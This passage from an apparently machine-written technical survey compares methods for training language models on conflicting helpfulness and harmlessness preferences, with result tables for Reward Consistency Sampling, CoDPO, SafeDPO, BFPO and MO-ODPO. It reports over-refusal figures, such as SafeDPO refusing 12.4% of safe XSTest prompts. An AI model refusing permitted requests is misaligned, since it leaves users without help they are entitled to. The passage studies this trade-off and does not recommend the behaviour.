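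MGDA-Decoupled moves towards equal losses. On this pair, the losses are equal when the margin is zero, which again gives the reference model's odds. RACO moves towards the optimum of the weighted loss. With a weight of 0.6 on helpfulness, β = 0.1 and a reference model equally likely to give either response, the optimal policy explains how to open the car 98% of the time. Each rule leads to a particular compromise between the two values but provides no basis for preferring it.

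Choosing weights doesn't work in every case either. If a model could set each pair's margin independently, every Pareto-optimal combination of DPO losses could be reached with some set of weights, because the losses are convex. But real models share parameters across pairs, and developers usually care about qualities such as win rates rather than losses. The earlier model with win rates of 64% on both objectives shows that there may be no weighted sum of scores that selects the compromise a developer prefers. To get that model, the developer would have to specify the compromise directly, for example by setting a minimum for each objective, or compare several trained models and choose one.

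## Changing the data or conditioning the model

No update can satisfy both labels on the locked-car pair, but a developer can remove the contradiction before training by dropping the pair, replacing one of its responses or choosing one label. Or they can keep both labels and give the model an extra input that determines which one applies.

### Keeping only the pairs on which objectives agree

In *Reward Consistency*, Xu, Tong and colleagues (2025) call a pair reward-consistent if the chosen response scores higher than the rejected one on every objective. They mainly study sequential training, in which a model already trained for harmlessness goes through a second DPO stage on helpfulness. In 40% of HelpSteer2's helpfulness pairs, the chosen response is no more harmless than the rejected one, so training on these pairs could undo the harmlessness training.

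They tested this by splitting the helpfulness pairs from UltraFeedback into consistent and inconsistent ones. The harmless rate below is the share of harmful requests that the model answered harmlessly, and the win rate compares its helpfulness with the SFT model's.

| Second-stage data | Harmless rate | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (harmlessness training only) | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| All helpfulness pairs | 56.5% | 72.3% |
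| Inconsistent pairs only | 43.1% | 74.1% |
| Consistent pairs only | 91.0% | 43.4% |

Training on consistent pairs preserved harmlessness but produced only about a fifth of the helpfulness gain. Part of the shortfall may come from having fewer training pairs.

Xu and colleagues also show that, in MODPO and SPO, the extra gradient from a second objective opposes the first objective's gradient exactly when the pair is not reward-consistent. For a single pair, however, both gradients act on the same margin, so this result nearly restates the definition of reward consistency. It doesn't rule out interference between pairs with different prompts, such as those about the frozen computer process and the neighbour's dog.

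### Building pairs without a conflict

Reward Consistency Sampling (RCS), from the same paper, replaces the lost pairs with new ones:

1. For each prompt, sample eight responses and add the two from the original pair.
2. Score all ten on the current objective and on those already trained. By default, the scores are the implicit rewards of models trained with DPO on one objective each.
3. Find every pair in which one response scores higher on all of these objectives.
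4. Train on the pair with the largest gap on the current objective.

With two objectives, every prompt produced a usable pair. This is unsurprising, because a prompt with ten untied responses can fail only if the two objectives rank them in exactly opposite orders. With three objectives, 30 of the roughly 10,000 prompts failed.

The next table gives harmless rates and helpfulness win rates after the second DPO stage on a Llama 3 model.

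| Second-stage data | UltraFeedback: harmless, helpful | HelpSteer2: harmless, helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Original helpfulness pairs | 56.5%, 72.3% | 71.2%, 60.2% |
| Mixed harmlessness and helpfulness pairs | 76.5%, 63.7% | 83.3%, 52.1% |
| Responses with the best and worst average scores | 74.6%, 66.9% | 80.8%, 55.4% |
| RCS | 84.4%, 71.1% | 84.2%, 62.9% |

Xu and colleagues report an average improvement of 13.37% in both the harmless rate and the helpfulness win rate. That figure matches the UltraFeedback results, where the average of the two scores rose 13.37 percentage points, from 64.41 to 77.78. But only the harmless rate improved there, by 27.89 points, while the win rate fell by 1.16 points. On HelpSteer2, both measures improved, and their average rose by 7.76 points.

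An ablation on HelpSteer2 separates the effect of consistency from that of new responses. Without the consistency requirement, the new pairs gave a harmless rate of 70.0% and a win rate of 69.6%. Requiring consistency raised harmlessness by 14 points and lowered helpfulness by 7. RCS still trades some helpfulness for harmlessness, but the new responses allow a better trade-off than the original pairs do.

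The advantage lasted through a third stage of training. After training on harmlessness, helpfulness and truthfulness in turn (the last two with UltraFeedback), the model had a harmless rate of 86.3% with RCS and 52.7% with the original pairs.

Li and colleagues also replace conflicting pairs. Their model generates responses and selects Pareto-optimal ones for DPO training. They report better trade-offs on two datasets than the baselines achieved.

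A new Pareto-optimal response avoids a conflict only when it is paired with a rejected response that it beats on both objectives. In an invented example, the wedge-and-rod explanation scores 9 for helpfulness and 2 for safety, the refusal scores 2 and 9, and advice to call a roadside service scores 7 and 8. All three are Pareto-optimal, so any two of them form a conflicting pair. The roadside advice could instead be paired with a vague answer that scores 5 and 6.

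### Evidence that conflicting pairs can help

The active-learning method of Vu and colleagues, OGC-DPO, leaves conflicting pairs in. It treats each combination of a response pair $z$ and an objective $k$ as a separate question for the labeller, and scores it by

$$u_k(z)=\big|q(z)-p_k(z)\big|\;\lVert\phi(z)\rVert_{V_k^{-1}}.$$

Here $q$ is the policy's preference for the first response, calculated from its margin, and $p_k$ is the predicted probability that objective $k$ favours that response. The vector φ is a compressed version of the pair's gradient direction, scaled to a standard length. The matrix $V_k$ records the directions that earlier labels for objective $k$ have covered, so the second factor falls as similar pairs are labelled. The algorithm selects the highest-scoring question, updates $V_k$ and repeats until it has used its label budget.

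In the earlier example, the policy matches the helpfulness prediction but is 0.8 away from the safety prediction, so the algorithm would query the safety label to correct the policy on safety.

When Vu and colleagues excluded conflicting pairs and spent the same budget on other pairs, the average reward fell in every setting, but the drop was large only for the Qwen and Llama models on PKU-SafeRLHF. The full method's advantage over random selection also varied. With Qwen, its average reward on PKU-SafeRLHF was 10.72, against 9.37 for random selection. On HelpSteer, the two scored 69.55 and 69.46, a difference smaller than the variation between evaluation seeds.

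Keeping separate labels for each objective can't by itself explain why conflicting pairs helped here. If training adds the two objectives' losses on a pair, the result is the same as pooling their labels. Separate labels matter when the algorithm can request only one of them, or when the optimiser combines the gradients in some other way. OGC-DPO meets both conditions, using RACO's clipped update to combine the gradients. But every method in the main comparison used separate labels and the same update, so the experiments don't show how much the labels or the update contributed.

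The starting model may explain more of the difference. Xu and colleagues began with a model already trained to be harmless, so training on consistent pairs only had to preserve that behaviour. Vu and colleagues trained on both objectives together, with 1,800 labels in total. If a model still needs to learn when safety should override helpfulness, discarding the pairs on which the two disagree removes the most direct examples of when it should.

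### Constraint drift and the balance threshold

Liu and Yan measure the drift that arises when preferences conflict with a separate score. They turn the score into a cost, so that a longer or incorrect response has a higher cost. A conflict pair is one whose chosen response has a higher cost than the rejected one, and "constraint drift" is the change in the policy's expected cost during DPO.

For small updates, learning the conflict pairs tends to raise the cost and learning the remaining, matching pairs tends to lower it. To estimate which effect is stronger before training, Liu and Yan compare the total cost differences in the data. Let $p_c$ be the share of conflict pairs and $\overline{|\Delta c|}$ the average cost difference within each group. The balance threshold is

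$$\rho^*_{\mathrm{eq}}=\frac{(1-p_c)\,\overline{|\Delta c|}_{\mathrm{match}}}{p_c\,\overline{|\Delta c|}_{\mathrm{conflict}}}.$$

Suppose that in 60 of 100 pairs the chosen response is 100 characters longer, and in the other 40 it is 120 characters shorter. The threshold is 4,800/6,000 = 0.8, so reducing the average weight of the 60 conflict pairs to 0.8 should stop the drift. A threshold of 1 or more means the data needs no correction.

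The formula relies on every pair having the same DPO weight at the start of training. It also assumes that learning a conflict pair changes the expected cost by about as much, per unit of cost difference, as learning a matching pair. To check the estimate, Liu and Yan trained models with different conflict weights and found the weight at which drift changed sign.

| Data | Preference | Score | Conflict pairs | Predicted threshold | Observed |
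|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | Helpfulness | Length | 57% | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| GSM8K | Detailed explanation | Correctness | 71% | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| ARC | Reward-model score | Correctness | 58% | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Math-Calc | Density of calculations | Correctness | 56% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Forum-post summaries | Human preference | Length | 58% | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness | Safety | 2.5% | 1 or more | No upward drift |

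The threshold correctly predicts which datasets need a correction, but this is an easy test. The only dataset that needs none has 2.5% conflict pairs and the others have at least 56%, so the conflict rate alone would have given the same answers. The predicted weight is also too high in four of the five other cases, which would leave some drift uncorrected. (The PKU-SafeRLHF rate is far below the one among Vu and colleagues' selected pairs, perhaps partly because Liu and Yan count ties as matching.)

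### How CoDPO corrects the drift

Liu and Yan's Conflict-aware DPO (CoDPO) applies two corrections. One, made before training, gives each conflict pair a weight $w=e^{-(s/\tau)^8}$, where $s$ is the size of the score difference and $\tau$ is set so that the average weight equals the threshold. A pair whose score difference is half of $\tau$ keeps 99.6% of its weight, while one whose difference is 20% larger than $\tau$ keeps about 1%, so in practice CoDPO keeps mild conflicts and filters out severe ones.

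During training, CoDPO also shifts the margin $m$, giving the loss

$$-w\log\sigma\big(\beta m+\beta\lambda\,\Delta c\big).$$

The cost difference $\Delta c$ is positive for a conflict pair, so the loss treats that pair as partly learned and gives its gradient less weight. Matching pairs get more weight. This is the same kind of margin adjustment as in MODPO, with cost as a negative reward. Every 500 steps, CoDPO estimates the policy's expected cost on the training pairs and raises λ if that cost has increased, up to a limit calculated from the data.

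The main comparison used Qwen2.5-7B. Drift is measured in characters for HelpSteer2 and as the probability of an incorrect answer for the other datasets. The preference score is the probability the policy gives the chosen response when it has to pick between the chosen and rejected responses.

| Data | Drift, DPO → CoDPO | Preference score, DPO → CoDPO |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | +59 → +18.7 | 0.566 → 0.640 |
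| GSM8K | +0.129 → +0.082 | 0.453 → 0.551 |
| ARC | +0.055 → +0.046 | 0.532 → 0.622 |
| Math-Calc | +0.071 → +0.066 | 0.652 → 0.757 |

CoDPO cut the drift by 68% on HelpSteer2 but by only 7% on Math-Calc. These figures are hard to reconcile with the study's other results. In the experiment that varied the conflict weight, ordinary DPO lengthened HelpSteer2 responses by 20 characters, not 59. Reducing the weight to 0.7 in that experiment slightly lowered the HelpSteer2 preference score, to 0.560, whereas CoDPO raised it to 0.640 at nearly the same average weight. The runs may have differed in some other setting, which would make the size of CoDPO's benefit uncertain.

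The measurements also cover only the two responses in each pair. When a judge model compared newly generated answers to HelpSteer2 prompts, CoDPO tied with ordinary DPO in 75.5% of comparisons and won 14.1%.

CoDPO is designed to keep the cost near its starting level. If the original model's answers are already too long, a successful correction will leave them too long. The compromise therefore depends on the starting model, as it does with plain MGDA on the locked-car pair.

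### Turning helpfulness and safety into one ordering

A developer who wants safety to take priority over helpfulness can build that rule into the preference labels. *SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) starts with pairs of responses ranked by helpfulness, with each response also labelled safe or unsafe. It leaves a pair unchanged if the chosen response is safe, swaps the two if only the rejected one is safe, and discards the pair if both are unsafe.

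In *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Torr and colleagues (2025) rank all four kinds of response. (They are not the Zhang and colleagues who trained the image-description model.) Helpful, safe responses come first, followed by less helpful but safe ones. Less helpful unsafe responses come third and helpful unsafe ones last, because detailed instructions for something harmful are worse than vague ones.

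Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization (BFPO) gives each pair a target margin and fits it by least squares, as IPO does. If $s_h$ and $s_l$ equal 1 when the more and less helpful responses are safe and 0 otherwise, the target is

$$m_{\text{target}}=\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\tfrac32 s_h-\tfrac12 s_l-\tfrac12\right).$$

The table uses the experiments' value of β = 0.01 (written τ in the paper). Positive margins favour the more helpful response.

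| More helpful response | Less helpful response | SafeDPO | BFPO target margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | Prefers the more helpful | +100 |
| Safe | Safe | Prefers the more helpful | +50 |
| Unsafe | Safe | Prefers the less helpful | −100 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Discards the pair | −50 |

On the locked-car pair, both methods favour the refusal whenever the explanation counts as unsafe. The developer has already decided which objective takes priority on such a pair, so neither method balances the two.

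### Results for SafeDPO

Kim and colleagues prove that SafeDPO has the same optimal policy as maximising helpfulness under a rule that forbids every unsafe response. That policy gives unsafe responses a probability of zero, so the optimal margin between a safe and an unsafe response is infinite. SafeDPO can also require an extra finite gap, Δ, between them. This doesn't change the optimum, but it strengthens the push to separate them during training. The model stayed safe with values of Δ up to 20, but a value of 50 made it less helpful.

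They trained a seven-billion-parameter Alpaca model on PKU-SafeRLHF and tested it on XSTest, which has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones. Some of the safe prompts resemble harmful requests, such as a question about how to kill someone in a video game.

| Training | Harmless answers to unsafe prompts | Refusals of safe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness | 14.5% | 0% |
| DPO on helpfulness, without pairs whose chosen response is unsafe | 26.5% | 0.4% |
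| DPO on harmlessness | 81.5% | 4.0% |
| SafeDPO | 100% | 12.4% |

Filtering did little because the starting model wasn't already safe. SafeDPO turned many of the discarded pairs into examples in which a safe response is preferred to a more helpful but unsafe one. This supports the view that conflicting pairs can be valuable if the developer has decided how to resolve them. However, the SafeDPO model refused 31 safe prompts, compared with 10 after DPO on harmlessness.

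The helpfulness results also depended on the judge. GPT-4 rated SafeDPO's answers as more helpful than any other method's. But when five people rated answers to 100 questions, SafeDPO scored 0.499 for helpfulness, below the SFT model's 0.868. SafeDPO scored higher for safety, at 0.943 compared with 0.430. Kim and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may favour safer answers even when asked about helpfulness, and that the human raters defined helpfulness differently from the dataset.

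### Results for BFPO

Zhang and colleagues first tested BFPO on four artificial responses. BFPO recovered the intended ranking, while DPO and IPO ranked the responses by helpfulness alone. But those two methods had received only the helpfulness labels, so the test doesn't show that they would fail with relabelled pairs.

The larger experiment trained Mistral-7B on 30,000 helpfulness pairs from UltraFeedback and 30,000 safety pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. Helpfulness is the AlpacaEval 2 score, and harmlessness is the share of harmless responses to prompts intended to elicit harmful ones.

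| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, safety pairs only | 4.3 | 96.9% |
| DPO, mixed pairs | 14.7 | 39.7% |
| IPO, mixed pairs | 13.2 | 89.8% |
| BFPO without balanced batches or the −½ in the target | 15.6 | 88.8% |
| BFPO | 13.3 | 95.2% |

BFPO scores 55 points higher than DPO on harmlessness with the same data, but IPO already scores 50 points higher than DPO. Most of the gain might therefore come from the squared loss that both methods use, which limits the margin, rather than from BFPO's ranking. BFPO was slightly less harmless than IPO when the constant was removed from its target and the two datasets were mixed at random. The constant and balanced batches produced the rest of the improvement but reduced helpfulness somewhat.

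The ranking may matter more when the data consists of difficult safety cases. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained the existing Zephyr model on 1,500 prompts that had made it produce harmful responses. BFPO raised the model's harmlessness from 62.9% to 88.8%, while DPO raised it to 74.4% and IPO to 72.8%.

### Giving the model the weights

A fixed ordering suits a developer who wants the same priorities for every user. If users need different trade-offs, the developer can instead put the weight of each objective in the prompt. *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (Gupta, Sullivan et al., 2025) introduces Multi-Objective Online DPO (MO-ODPO), which trains a single model to follow these weights.

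For each prompt, the algorithm draws random weights that add up to 1 and writes them before the prompt, for example "Helpfulness: 0.8, Harmlessness: 0.2". The policy generates two responses, and a separate reward model for each objective scores them without being given the weights. The response with the higher weighted sum of scores becomes the chosen one, and the algorithm updates the policy with a DPO step on the pair, with the weights still in the prompt.

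Suppose an explanation of how to open the car scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness, and a refusal scores 0.3 and 0.8. With a helpfulness weight of 0.8, the explanation wins 0.76 to 0.40, but with a weight of 0.2, the refusal wins 0.70 to 0.34. The two labels no longer contradict each other because they belong to prompts with different weights.

Gupta and colleagues tested MO-ODPO on two sizes of Google's PaLM 2 model with two pairs of objectives: helpfulness and harmlessness on HH-RLHF, and the quality and factual consistency of forum-post summaries. MO-ODPO gave better trade-offs than three of the four alternatives. The fourth, an online version of DPO soups, scored higher on each objective taken separately, though they judge its trade-offs to be worse. MO-ODPO's responses also won against those of every alternative in comparisons judged by Gemini 1.0 Ultra.

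The distribution of objective weights used in training affects whether the model learns to follow them. On HH-RLHF, when most of the sampled weights were near 0 or 1, the model could be helpful or harmless but couldn't balance the two. On the summarisation task, when most of the weights were near an even split, the model gave similar responses whatever weights the prompt specified. The best distribution differed between the two tasks, so developers would probably need to tune it for each new set of objectives.

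Conditioned One-Shot DPO (COS-DPO) also takes the weights as input, but it trains on fixed preference pairs with a weighted sum of the objectives' DPO losses. The earlier formula for pooled labels then applies separately at each setting of the weights. On the locked-car pair, with β = 0.1 and equal starting odds, raising the helpfulness weight from 0.45 to 0.55 raises the optimal policy's probability of explaining from 12% to 88%. A small change in the weights can therefore reverse the model's behaviour on a disputed request, even if its average scores across many prompts change smoothly.

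### Who sets the weights

Conditioning stops opposite labels from competing during training, but someone still has to choose the weights when the model is in use. If users choose, a user who sets the harmlessness weight to zero may get the car-opening instructions. A developer who wants to prevent this has to limit the range of weights users can choose, which means deciding how much safety the model must keep.

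The weights also don't guarantee a particular behaviour, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge. In one of their examples, a user asked how to use a fake identity to get a job as a bank teller. With a helpfulness weight of 0.2, the model refused. At 0.8, it advised against the plan but listed the risks in more detail. Someone choosing weights would need to test each setting, because the effect of a 0.8 helpfulness weight depends on the reward models and prompts used in training.

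Most users will probably never set any weights, so the developer also has to choose default weights. Those users get one compromise between helpfulness and harmlessness, as they would from a model trained on a single weighted sum.
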